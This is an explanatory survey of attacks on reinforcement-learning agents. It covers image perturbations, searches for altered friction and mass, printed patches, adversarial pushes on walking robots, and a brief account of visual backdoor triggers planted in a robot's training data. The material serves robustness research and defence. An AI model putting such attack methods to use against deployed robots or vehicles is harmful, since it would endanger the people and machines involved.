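# Attacks on reinforcement-learning agents through altered environment dynamics and printed patterns

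## How an attacker can act through an agent's surroundings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and over many attempts learns to favour the actions that earn more. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go and Atari games, control robot arms and drive cars. Training produces a policy, a function that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. This function is usually a neural network. Researchers first found in image classifiers that a small, carefully computed change to a picture can make a neural network mislabel it, and policies are vulnerable to the same kind of change in what they observe. An attacker can also tamper with the environment in which the agent acts.

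For example, a delivery robot might carry parcels along an office corridor. A camera on its front takes pictures, and a policy turns each picture into a command to the wheels. Someone who wants the robot to crash could break into its software and edit the pictures before they reach the policy. They could instead make the floor slippery or tape a printed poster to the wall.

### The decision process and the control loop

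The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which has five parts. The state s describes the situation completely, which for the robot means its position, its speed and the layout of the corridor. The action a is the wheel command. The transition dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function assigns a number to each step, such as +10 for delivering a parcel and −10 for hitting a wall. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

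The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. With γ = 0.99, a parcel delivered a hundred steps from now adds about 3.7 to the return instead of 10. A related quantity, the Q-value, is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For a policy that always takes the same action a′ in a given state s′, it satisfies

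Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Q(s′, a′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The dynamics sit inside this formula. A robot that learned its Q-values on a dry floor learned them for the dry floor's P. On a wet one the same command has a different true value, and the network goes on using the old estimate.

Several of the agents attacked in this literature were trained with one of two algorithms. Deep Q-networks (DQN) suit tasks with a short list of possible actions. A neural network estimates the Q-value of every action for the current input, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) suits continuous actions, such as a steering angle or a joint torque, where the options can't all be listed. It trains two networks together, a critic that estimates Q-values and an actor that learns to output actions with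 high estimates. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reports attacks on both kinds of agent.

A robot with a camera never receives the state itself, only a picture of part of it. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field, therefore use the partially observable version of the model, which adds a function from states to observations. Writing out two more quantities makes the points of attack visible. Let m stand for the physical parameters of the world (friction, mass, applied forces) and c for the appearance of the scene (colours, textures, whatever hangs on the walls). One turn of the control loop is then

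o = g(s, c)  (the camera produces an image)

a ~ π(· | o)  (the policy produces an action)

s′ ~ P(· | s, a, m)  (the world produces the next state)

and the loop starts again from s′. Real policies often take the last few images instead of one, which changes nothing essential. Nor does the training method matter to the loop. Many of the driving systems and robot arms that researchers have attacked with printed patterns learned by imitating examples, with no reward at all, and the same three lines describe them.

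### Where each attacker acts

The intruder in the robot's software carries out an observation attack by changing o after the camera has captured it. The policy then receives o + δ, where δ is a perturbation the attacker has computed. In a recent example, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker adds a bounded perturbation to the policy's input at every control step, while the physical state evolves under the unaltered P. The attacker in *WMAttack* (2026), which targets agents that plan with a learned model of their world, also cannot alter the dynamics, so the return falls only if the false input leads to worse actions. If the altered image makes the delivery robot's policy output "left", the robot turns left as it normally would, but if the policy still outputs "straight on", the attack has no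 effect at that step.

An attacker who makes the floor slippery changes m, which makes this a dynamics attack. The camera image is accurate and the policy outputs its usual command, but the robot slides. According to Schott and colleagues, altering an observation at a single step affects the future only by changing the agent's decision, whereas altering a transition directly changes the next state, and with it the rest of the trajectory, whatever the policy does.

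An agent can sometimes recover from a dynamics attack because it still sees the result. If the attack moves a robot closer to a wall than it should be, the next camera image shows this, and a policy trained on such positions may steer back. An attacker who has broken into the robot's software can send a false image at every step, including the steps on which the policy would have recovered. Dynamics attacks are therefore not necessarily stronger than attacks on the agent's observations.

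The poster changes c but leaves P and m unchanged. Although it is a physical addition to the environment, it weighs a few grams and hangs clear of the wheels, so for any given position, speed and wheel command, the robot's next position has the same probabilities as it had without the poster. The poster can do harm only by changing the image and, through it, the action the policy chooses, just as with the software edit. Pan and colleagues computed their printed patch with algorithms they had first developed for observation attacks.

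A printed pattern lets an attacker act without touching the robot, but it is more limited than a software edit, which can alter every pixel and change with every frame. A poster fills only part of the view, and the attacker has to fix its pattern in advance, so the pattern must work from many distances and angles and under different lights. The usual technique for this is expectation over transformation, which optimises the pattern's average effect over many simulated views.

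Whether a poster counts as a different kind of attack from a slippery floor depends on how we define the state. If the state s includes the colours on the walls, putting up a poster changes the state, and under the survey's scheme any interference with the state counts as an alteration of the transition function. A poster put up while the robot is on its way would then be a dynamics attack, while one that was there from the start would be an unusual initial state. The poster is physically the same in both cases. Treating appearance separately is still worthwhile because slipping on a floor and misreading a poster need different repairs. A robot that slides needs better control on low-friction floors, while a robot that a poster diverts needs to interpret its images better.

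Moving an object can change both what an agent sees and what it can do, however the attack is classified. A crate in the middle of a corridor, for example, changes the robot's view and also where it can go. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) studies changes of this general kind, but only static ones that could have arisen in the original environment. Such changes are hard to recognize as an attack, and they may also occur by accident when the environment where the agent is used differs from the one where it was trained.

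An attacker can also alter the commands sent to the motors. If the policy outputs one steering angle and the wheels receive a slightly different one, the survey classes this as altered dynamics, because the effect on the policy is the same as if the environment had responded abnormally. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper by Pan and colleagues, treats attacks on actions as a separate category. It describes two routes, a compromised actuator and a flaw in the wireless link that carries the commands. Both require a way into the machine, so this attacker is more like someone who breaks into the software than someone who changes the physical surroundings.

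### Why attack the surroundings at all

Research on these attacks began with edited images. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues altered the screen images that reached policies trained on four Atari games. Changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more in many cases. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) reported similar fragility on the game Pong.

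Ordinary 8-bit images store brightness in steps of about 0.004, so a perturbation of 0.001 disappears when the image returns to that format, as Huang and colleagues point out. The attacker has to add it to the numbers inside the program, after the camera has recorded the image. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) objected more generally that an attacker usually cannot directly change another agent's input. Pedestrians and other drivers can influence what a self-driving car's camera records, but only in physically possible ways, and they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. An attacker who can change the input directly may well be able to send false motor commands too, and would then have little need for a subtle perturbation.

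Xiao and colleagues list plausible ways to tamper with the image stream, including malicious code in the software that processes the camera's pictures and interference with images that a robot sends by radio to a separate computer, as small robots often do. Ordinary computer security addresses break-ins like these, but it doesn't stop someone from making a floor slippery or putting up a poster. Pan and colleagues judged dynamics attacks the more realistic risk because the attacker needs access to the road but not to the policy's software. Huang and colleagues had already speculated in 2017 that paint on a road surface could confuse a car's lane-following policy.

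### What the attacker knows and wants

An attacker's access to the robot during the attack is separate from their knowledge of its policy. They can tape up a poster without knowing anything about the policy, but designing the pattern printed on it may require a complete copy of the network.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters, and so can calculate a gradient that shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase some measure of error. The fast gradient sign method, which Huang and colleagues used, changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error, in a single step: δ = ε · sign(∇J), where J is the error measure and ε is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel.

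A black-box attacker doesn't know the policy's parameters or, usually, its architecture. Black-box attackers differ mainly in whether they can query the policy by feeding it inputs and reading the outputs. Pan and colleagues consider this realistic wherever a company ships an executable copy to customers or offers the agent as an online service. With queries, an attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging each pixel up and then down and recording the difference in output. This takes two queries per pixel, or 14,112 for an image of 84 by 84 pixels. Pan and colleagues cut this to between about 1,200 and 6,000 by concentrating on regions where the first few samples showed large effects, though the attack was weaker at the low end of that range.

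Without queries, the attacker can train a substitute policy on the same task, attack the substitute, and hope that the result carries over. Huang and colleagues found that it often does, though less well the less the attacker knows about how the victim learned. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* has less still, only recordings of the task done safely, and these need not even come from the victim. (The attack itself still edits the input stream, so a modest demand for knowledge sits beside a heavy demand for access.)

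The dynamics attack of Pan and colleagues has the opposite requirements. An attacker can apply it without access to the software, but must query the victim's policy to find it, because the search for harmful physical parameters runs the policy repeatedly under different conditions. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, which helps the attacker because any weakness found this way remains in the model.

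Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack seeks any failure, defined mathematically as the lowest expected return. A targeted attack seeks a particular outcome, such as the delivery robot ending up in the loading bay, and the attacker writes a separate reward for it. *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021) describes an object with a computed pattern that is meant to take over a driving policy briefly and, for example, make the car park itself. According to the paper, earlier targeted attacks had relied on editing the input in real time, and earlier physical attacks had been untargeted. An attack can also target a single action while serving the general aim of making the robot do badly. Pan and colleagues did this with their printed patch, choosing as the target the action with the worst prospects in the original image.

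How much the attacker may change matters as much as the attacker's aim. Researchers usually cap the change per pixel for edited images, and Pan and colleagues kept physical parameters within 10% of their original values. Without such a limit, a failure reveals little about the policy, since no controller can stop a robot on a frictionless floor. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a heavy disturbance in open ground, but the same disturbance on the bridge may make the crossing impossible for any policy, so a fixed limit can be lenient in some places and too severe in others.

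All the attacks so far happen at test time, after training has finished. An attacker can also interfere during training, and the damage then becomes part of the policy. In environment poisoning, the attacker alters the environment in which the agent is learning so that it learns a policy the attacker has chosen. In a backdoor attack, the attacker makes the policy learn a response to a rare signal. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on a physical mobile robot. The attacker inserts a visual trigger into a small share of the training data, and the trained policy should behave normally until the trigger appears. The attacker cannot alter readings from the robot's other sensors, such as LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, so the trigger has to work through the camera alone while the rest of the robot's input remains correct.

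## Searching for physical parameters that make a trained policy fail

The simplest dynamics attack changes a physical parameter, such as mass or friction, before an episode (one run of the task) and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. For example, the road might be slightly more slippery than it was in training, or the robot slightly heavier. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) distinguishes these attacks from ones that apply outside forces to the agent. The attacker only has to choose the parameter values, and Pan and colleagues proposed a way to search for values that make a trained policy fail in a way the attacker has picked in advance.

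### The attacker's objective

The victim's policy π has finished training and does not change. M stands for the environment's dynamics, which here means a list of physical parameters. The attacker picks a step t and a target state s′_t, and looks for

M′ = argmin_M ‖ s′_t − E[s_t] ‖.

The prime on s′_t marks the attacker's target, whereas in P(s′ | s, a) it marked the next state. s_t is the state the victim reaches at step t if it starts from a given state s₀ and follows π under the parameters M. The double bars mean the straight-line distance between the two states, treated as lists of numbers, and "argmin" selects the M that minimizes this distance. Pan and colleagues give as example targets a hopping robot that turns over and a self-driving car that leaves the road and hits obstacles.

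The formula contains an expectation, E, because the policy or the world may behave randomly, so the same M can lead to different states. The average can be misleading because it may be a state the victim never reaches. For example, if a car swerves left on half its runs and right on the other half, its average position is in the middle of the road. If every run starts from the same state and nothing in the simulator is random, the average is the one state the victim reaches.

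### Searching without a gradient

An attacker who edits an image can calculate from the network how each pixel affects the output. To do the same for friction, the attacker would have to trace its effect through the physics. Friction alters the state after the first step, which alters what the policy observes, which alters its second action, and so on up to step t. If F is the function that computes the next state, the calculation at each step is

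ds_{k+1}/dM = ∂F/∂M + (∂F/∂s + ∂F/∂a · ∂π/∂s) · ds_k/dM.

Gradient-based search requires derivatives of both the simulator and the policy at every step. Pan and colleagues point out that the transition model usually isn't differentiable. For example, the forces on a robot's foot jump when it touches the ground. The driving policy they attacked also chooses among nine separate actions, so a tiny change in its input either has no effect or switches the car to a different action. A black-box attacker doesn't know the policy's derivatives in any case.

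The first of their two methods is random search. The attacker draws a set of parameters at random within the permitted range, runs the victim, measures how far it ends up from the target, and repeats. The attacker only needs to be able to run the policy, but the search doesn't use the results of earlier draws to choose later ones. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with only three settings each (low, original and high) give 59,049 combinations, and testing each one takes a complete run.

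The second method trains another agent to make the proposals, using DDPG, the algorithm for continuous actions. The search repeats five steps:

1. The attacking agent receives the current physical parameters and outputs new ones within the permitted range.
2. The attacker's program loads the new parameters into the simulator. For the driving simulator, this means rewriting the files that define the road and recompiling them.
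3. The victim runs with its policy unchanged.
4. The attacking agent receives a reward of 1/‖s_t − s′_t‖, which is larger the closer the victim came to the target.
5. The program stores the proposal with its reward and updates the attacking agent from the stored trials.

Each action of the attacking agent therefore requires a full run of the victim. DDPG gets around the missing gradient by training a critic network to predict the reward from the proposed parameters. Because the critic is a neural network, it has a gradient that the actor network can use to improve its proposals.

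DDPG is more elaborate than this search requires. Reinforcement learning is designed for problems in which one action affects the situation the next one faces, but here every run of the victim starts afresh, so the reward depends only on the latest proposal. A general-purpose optimiser could run the same search. The attacker could also estimate a gradient by slightly raising and lowering each parameter, as Pan and colleagues did with pixels. With ten road parameters, each estimate would take only 20 runs, though it would be noisy wherever contacts make the outcome change abruptly. Pan and colleagues compared the learned search only with random search.

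### What the searches found

Pan and colleagues tested both searches on three simulated tasks. Two were standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, HalfCheetah (a flat, two-legged running figure) and Hopper (a one-legged figure), with policies trained with DDPG. The third was driving in the racing simulator TORCS, with a policy trained with DQN. All changes stayed within the 10% limit. The distances in the table are between the state the victim reached and the attacker's target, so smaller is better for the attacker.

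| Task | Parameters changed | How many numbers | Random search | Learned search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | body mass and inertia | 32 | 7.91 | 5.76 | 27% |
| Hopper | body mass and inertia | 20 | 1.89 | 0.0017 | 99.9% |
| TORCS | road friction and bump size | 10 | 25.02 | 22.75 | 9% |

Four of the 20 numbers for Hopper probably have no effect. Hopper has four body segments, so *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026), which trains policies over varied physics, varies four masses. Each segment has a mass and three moments of inertia (resistance to rotation about each axis), which makes 16 numbers. The other four probably belong to the fixed "world" body, which MuJoCo stores with the segments and which has no mass to change. HalfCheetah has seven segments, so the same count gives 28 useful numbers out of 32.

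The learned search did better on all three tasks but came near the target only on Hopper. The shape of the reward may partly explain this, though Pan and colleagues did not test that explanation. The reward rises only from 0.040 to 0.044 as the distance falls from 25.02 to 22.75, so a search that starts far from its target gets almost no sign that it is improving and may wander. At Hopper's final distance the reward is about 590, which gives strong guidance to a search that happens to come close. Having fewer parameters doesn't explain Hopper's result, since TORCS had the fewest and showed the smallest gain.

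The targets may also have been out of reach within the 10% limit. In the earlier version of the paper, Pan and colleagues show four sequences of images for each task: the victim under normal dynamics, under "abnormal" dynamics, and under the dynamics that each search found. The target is the last state of the abnormal run, so some set of parameters led the victim there. The paper does not specify whether those parameters lay within the limit. If they did, a perfect solution existed and the search failed to find it on HalfCheetah and TORCS. Otherwise, there may have been no better solution to find.

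Pan and colleagues don't report how far from the target the victim ends up when nobody interferes, which also makes the distances hard to interpret. An attack that brings the car to 22.75 units from the target has achieved a lot if the unattacked car would have ended up 100 units away, but very little if it would have ended up 26 units away. They judge from the images that the learned search produced final states similar to the target, but for TORCS the measured distance was only 9% lower than with random guessing.

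The paper and its appendix give one distance for each search on each task, without repeated seeds (independent runs with different random numbers), a measure of spread, or the number of trials each search used. Both methods rely on random proposals, so a 9% difference between them could easily be luck, though Hopper's thousandfold difference is unlikely to be luck alone. By contrast, *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) tests a simulated walking figure with five seeds per setting and reports 95% confidence intervals. It also varies mass, inertia, friction and motor torque much more widely, from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values, and treats 0.8 to 1.2 as within the range that training covers. By that standard, the 10% limit is strict, and a policy that fails inside it has a serious weakness.

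### A car with half a metre to spare

A small change in friction can matter a great deal when the original margin was thin. Suppose a driving policy brings a car towards an obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and starts braking 26 m before it, as hard as the tyres allow. If the friction coefficient is μ and gravity is g = 9.81 m/s², the car needs a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

to stop. With μ = 0.80 this is 25.5 m, and the car stops half a metre short of the obstacle. An attacker who reduces friction by 10%, to 0.72, lengthens the stopping distance to 28.3 m. The speed at the obstacle is then √(v² − 2μg · 26), or about 5.7 m/s, roughly 20 km/h. The policy has done exactly what it did before. In fact, any friction below about 0.784 causes a collision, so a reduction of just over 2% is enough.

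This example needs no search because a formula gives the answer. If the attacker's target were a collision at 5.7 m/s, the argmin would be μ = 0.72. Learned search is for cases where no such formula exists, such as a robot with many joints whose feet repeatedly hit the ground.

A policy that reacts to slip could avoid the crash if it detects the slip early enough. The camera image doesn't show friction directly, but the policy can infer it from several consecutive images or a speed sensor, by comparing how fast the car slows with how fast it should slow. At full braking, the car loses 7.85 m/s every second on the original road and 7.06 m/s on the altered one. If the policy first detects the difference during the emergency stop, braking harder won't help, because the tyres are already at their limit. Steering around the obstacle might still work, but tyres using all their grip to brake have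 little left for turning.

If the policy detects the slippery surface a little earlier, for example during gentle braking at the previous bend, it needs only a small correction. The car stops just in time if it starts braking 2.3 m sooner, about 0.12 seconds at that speed, or if it approaches at 19.1 m/s instead of 20. Training on only one surface gives a policy no incentive to learn this response, so some developers train policies on many surfaces.

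### How realistic the attack is

In the earlier version of their paper, Pan and colleagues suggest that someone could change the surface of a road, or the distribution of mass in a robot so that it loses its balance. They consider dynamics attacks the more realistic risk because neither change requires electronic tampering. This is a good argument about how an attacker could make such a change, but the attacker also has to find one that makes the policy fail.

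The search takes many runs of the victim's policy, and on a real car each run would mean resurfacing a road and risking a crash. In practice, the attacker therefore needs a simulator and a copy of the policy to run in it, and the simulator's error must be smaller than the change being made. Suppose the attacker in the braking example believes the road's friction is 0.80 when it is really 0.88. Reducing the real friction by 10% gives 0.792, the car stops in 25.7 m, and the attack fails. Pan and colleagues criticise an earlier method of adversarial training because it relies on an accurate model of the dynamics, which may not be available for real robots. Their own search has the same weakness when used to attack a real machine.

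The attacker must then reproduce the chosen parameter values physically. In MuJoCo, a program can raise the mass of a robot's shin by 6% and lower one of its moments of inertia by 4%. A person with weights and tape can't set these separately, because adding mass at any point changes both. The published attack varies every parameter independently, but it could have included this restriction, for example by searching only over where to attach a fixed weight.

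The search is useful to an attacker who wants a change too small to notice or one particular kind of failure. Errors in the simulator also matter most in these cases. An attacker with neither goal can skip the search. For example, making a road extremely slippery will cause accidents even if the attacker knows nothing about the policy, and it would endanger human drivers too.

All the dynamics results are from simulation, and the experiment on a physical robot in the same paper used a printed patch. Pan and colleagues report how much reward the victims lost under edited images but not under altered dynamics, so their results can't show which attack did more damage. The experiments support the claim that small physical changes can steer a simulated policy towards a chosen state, at least on Hopper, but they don't establish that an outsider could do this to a real machine.

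### Searches and fault tests since 2025

Developers face fewer of these obstacles than attackers because they already have the policy and a simulator, and they can run thousands of trials without risking detection. Pan and colleagues suggested that their attack could help find the environments in which an agent is vulnerable, and most of the more recent searches over physical parameters have this purpose.

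Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, searched for conditions under which a simulated robot arm fails to pick up an object and put it down. The search covered eight parameters, including the object's friction (0.05 to 1.2), mass (0.05 to 2 kg), size and centre of mass. It began with 20,000 trials spread evenly over the whole range, half on an arm with a two-fingered gripper and half on one with a suction gripper. Kim then ran another 10,000 trials on the two-fingered arm in the region where 30% to 70% of the first trials had succeeded. The whole search took under 14 hours on a single graphics card.

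The purpose of the second stage was to locate the boundary between success and failure, so it differs from an attacker's search for the worst outcome. The two-fingered arm succeeded in 33.3% of the evenly spread trials and 63.9% of the later ones. From the results, Kim derived a formula for the friction at which failure becomes as likely as success, given the object's mass m in kilograms:

μ*(m) = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

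An object of 0.3 kg needs a friction of about 0.49, and one of 1 kg needs about 0.82. An attacker could also use a map like this to find the smallest change that takes an object across the boundary. The map is only approximate. Given one failed trial and one successful one, the underlying risk model rates the failed one as riskier 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The controller in these trials followed a fixed script, so the map is not evidence about learned policies. Kim, who also developed the tool, tested seven learned models on a separate set of 68 scenarios, and all seven failed in every scenario, including the ordinary ones. One of them had succeeded in 97.65% of trials in a different simulator, and Kim attributes the failures to the change of simulator. Because the models never succeeded, these tests can't show which physical parameters make them fail.

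*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a search for changes to an object's shape that make an existing manipulation policy fail. The search covered three tasks: grasping rigid objects, precise insertion, and moving objects with hinged or sliding parts. It caused significant failures in all three, even when a constraint kept the deformations small. This is only partly a dynamics attack, because shape is a fixed physical property like mass but is also visible. A grasp might fail because the fingers slipped on the new surface or because the policy misjudged the shape from its sensor data.

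Most other recent tests use faults that the researchers chose beforehand. Many of them examine vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor actions. These models usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, tested nine of them in simulation under eleven kinds of change to the robot's hardware and set-up, such as worn gripper pads or a different control rate, with 500 episodes per condition. Training on altered images did not protect the models against faults that left the camera's view unchanged. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) simulates heavy payloads and worn joints, combining friction with other errors such as looseness in the gears.

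A fixed list can underestimate what a search would find, as results from Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, illustrate. They multiplied the friction in one joint of a simulated arm by 150 and tested a model called π0.5 on a standard set of manipulation tasks. Its success rate fell from 96.6% to 61.4% on average over the arm's seven joints. The average hides large differences. With the friction in joint 5 (counting from 0) the model still succeeded 87.9% of the time, but with the same friction in joint 3 it succeeded only 9.6% of the time. Doubling the friction again, to 300 times normal, lowered the average by only about six points. An attacker who could choose the joint would choose joint 3, and even a crude search would find it. (Friction of 150 times normal is of course far outside a 10% limit,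 so these figures don't reveal how the model would cope with subtle changes.)

Jo and colleagues also tested how well a policy recovers from a temporary fault. They locked a joint for a number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue with the arm working normally. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy completed the task. A policy that can observe the effects of an attack therefore can't always recover from them, especially when the robot has ended up in a state it never reached in training.

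To correct the arm's motion during a fault, a small added network estimates from the joints' recent movements which joint is faulty and adjusts the arm's commands accordingly. It works on the same principle as a driving policy that reacts to slip. With friction at 150 times normal, the network raised the average success rate from 61.4% to 66.6%, even though its training had included only locked joints. The rate rose from 46.6% to 63.0% on joint 2, but only from 9.6% to 11.8% on joint 3.

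*RoboAda* (2026) reports two illustrative runs in which adjusting the commands to a simulated arm was enough to complete the task. In one run, the arm carried an extra load of 35 newtons, the weight of about 3.6 kg. In the other, one joint worked at 80% of its normal torque. The unmodified policy planned the right route both times but ran out of time, after 280 and 520 steps respectively. With a component that adapted its behaviour during the run, it finished in 167 and 217 steps. Neither the load nor the weakened joint was visible beforehand, so the policy could detect them only by moving the arm.

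## Disturbing forces, moved objects and opposing agents

A change to friction or mass stays constant for the whole run. An attacker can also push a robot as it moves, choosing each push based on the robot's current posture, or control another robot that competes with it. Rearranging the scene before the robot starts is easier. Many of these experiments use walking robots because they fall easily, which gives the attacker the clear goal of making them fall.

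### Weak joints and uneven legs

Even a constant error can make a walking robot fall. In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) multiplied the torque command to each joint by a fixed factor, so that one joint might always push 30% too hard and another 30% too weakly. They attacked two simulated robots trained by reinforcement learning to walk: Ant, with four legs and eight joints, and Humanoid, with two legs and 17 joints. They chose the factors by differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates and creates new ones by adding a scaled difference between two of them to the best one so far. A new candidate replaces an old one if it gives the robot a lower average return.

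Errors of up to 30% significantly lowered Ant's return. At 50%, most of the final candidates increased the torque in the hip and ankle of the leg that did most of the walking, which pushed the body up too hard and tipped it over. Humanoid's return did not change even at 50%. Otomo and colleagues suggest that Humanoid learned how not to fall because it fell so often in training.

If so, what Humanoid learned didn't protect it from changes in its own proportions. *Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots* (Azakami, Kera and Kawamoto, 2022) used the same kind of search to alter the length or thickness of body parts, and Humanoid was the most fragile robot. Changes of 1% cut its return significantly, and changes of up to 10% reduced it almost to zero. Length changes of up to 5% cut Ant's return by 60% and that of Walker2d, a flat two-legged figure, by 82%. The search lengthened Walker2d's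 right leg and shortened its left. An attacker is unlikely to resize a robot's legs, and Azakami and colleagues have in mind changes caused by corrosion, dirt and dents.

### Learned pushes

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, object that extreme torque failures are uncommon in real use and that Ant is a simplified model. They attacked walking policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that also exists as hardware. Their attacker, called the adversary, is a policy trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed walking policy. It receives the same observations as the walking policy and chooses a new disturbance at every control step. It could learn, for example, to push the robot sideways just as a foot leaves the ground.

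Training looks for the adversary that maximizes

E[ Σ γᵗ (−1_alive + r_aux) ] − λ · ∏ᵢ ‖θᵢ‖∞.

The term 1_alive equals 1 on every step until the robot fails, for example by falling over or hitting its base on something. The adversary therefore scores best by causing a failure quickly. Until it has caused one, though, this penalty gives it no guidance, because every attempt costs the same. The auxiliary reward gives it credit for coming close:

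r_aux = c_orient · g_z + c_shake · (ω_x² + ω_y²) + c_torque · Σⱼ max(0, |τⱼ| / τ_lim,j − 1).

Here g_z measures tilt and rises from −1 for a standing robot to 1 for an overturned one. The ω terms measure how fast the body is rolling and pitching, and the sum adds up how far the torque τⱼ in each joint exceeds that joint's limit. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues set c_torque to 5, so a joint 20% over its limit earned the adversary one point per step, the same amount the adversary lost per step while the robot stayed up.

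Shi and colleagues also tried a simpler reward for the adversary, the negative of the walking policy's own reward, as in robust adversarial reinforcement learning, but the robot didn't fall. A walking policy's reward includes penalties for moving at the wrong speed or using too much torque, and a fall ends the episode and stops these penalties. The adversary therefore did better by keeping the robot upright and making it walk badly. The adversary also failed to cause falls when the researchers removed the 1_alive penalty from their own reward. When they removed the tilt and shaking terms, it still succeeded but needed 650 training iterations instead of 240.

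The last part of the objective makes the disturbances more realistic. Without it, the adversary tends to switch abruptly between full force in opposite directions, which real disturbances rarely do. θᵢ is the weights in layer i of the adversary's network, and ‖θᵢ‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one unit in that layer. With common activation functions, the product of these sums across all layers limits how sharply the output can respond to the input. If the product is 50 and no observation changes by more than 0.1 between two steps, no output can change by more than 5. The coefficient λ sets how heavily training penalizes a large product.

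Shi and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simple walking policy with no view of the terrain. In simulation, they told the robot to walk forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s and let the adversary push its body horizontally with up to 100 N along each axis, about a fifth of the weight of a 50 kg robot. They compared the adversary with four standard tests of the same strength: a constant push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions at the same rate, and impacts lasting 0.2 seconds. None of the standard tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

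Preset disturbances are still a common test. Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, report that their controller for a four-legged robot survived 77.29% of a grid of simulated disturbances, compared with 50.35% for a model-based reference controller. The survival rates are a fair comparison of the two controllers, but they don't measure how well either would cope with weaker pushes timed to the robot's steps.

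People don't find such weaknesses easily either. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to make the simulated robot fall. The volunteers used joysticks that controlled the pushes and could override the robot's sideways and turning commands. Each had five minutes, and three of them succeeded. In their successful attacks, the robot stayed up for between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average. For a fair comparison, the researchers trained an adversary that could not see the joint readings and could change its output only five times a second. The robot stayed up for 1.38 seconds on average against this adversary.

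Attacks can also help improve the policy. Shi and colleagues let the adversary push sideways in only one direction and fine-tuned the walking policy (continued its training) under its attacks. They then trained a new adversary that could push in both directions. The robot fell again, mainly because the new adversary pushed in the direction that the fine-tuning had left out. In a related experiment, two rounds of attack and fine-tuning found and repaired a weakness on one side, then on the other.

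### The controller from the DARPA challenge

A team called CERBERUS used a much stronger ANYmal policy in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in underground environments. This policy also measures the height of the ground around the robot and has a memory of earlier observations, and it rarely fails in the field. Shi and colleagues let their adversary disturb it in three ways:

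- forces of up to 15 N on the feet, which imitate stumbling and slipping
- changes to the commanded velocity of up to 0.5 m/s, and to the turning rate of up to 0.5 radians per second
- errors of up to 3° in the robot's estimate of its own orientation.

Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step. The foot forces are a dynamics attack, while the false orientation is an observation attack.

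None of these disturbances alone made the robot fall, but any two together did. The adversary also learned to use the terrain. On stairs, it turned the robot towards an edge before making it fall, while on flat ground it attacked directly.

All the learned force attacks were simulated, because the researchers could not reproduce the forces accurately on a real robot. On the real ANYmal, they used only false commands and orientation errors. The robot stayed up with errors of up to 2° but lost its balance with errors of up to 3°, when an automatic stop prevented a damaging fall. Both results matched the simulation, which is good evidence that the simulator predicts this kind of failure, but they don't show that learned pushes would work on a real robot.

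Errors of this size also occur without an attacker. When Shi and colleagues compared the robot's orientation estimate with motion-capture measurements on a flat indoor floor, the error peaked at almost 3°. They conclude that the risk of such a failure in normal operation is not negligible. However, the attack combines particular sequences of errors and commands, and an accidental failure would need a similar combination. The policy's good record in the field suggests that this is rare.

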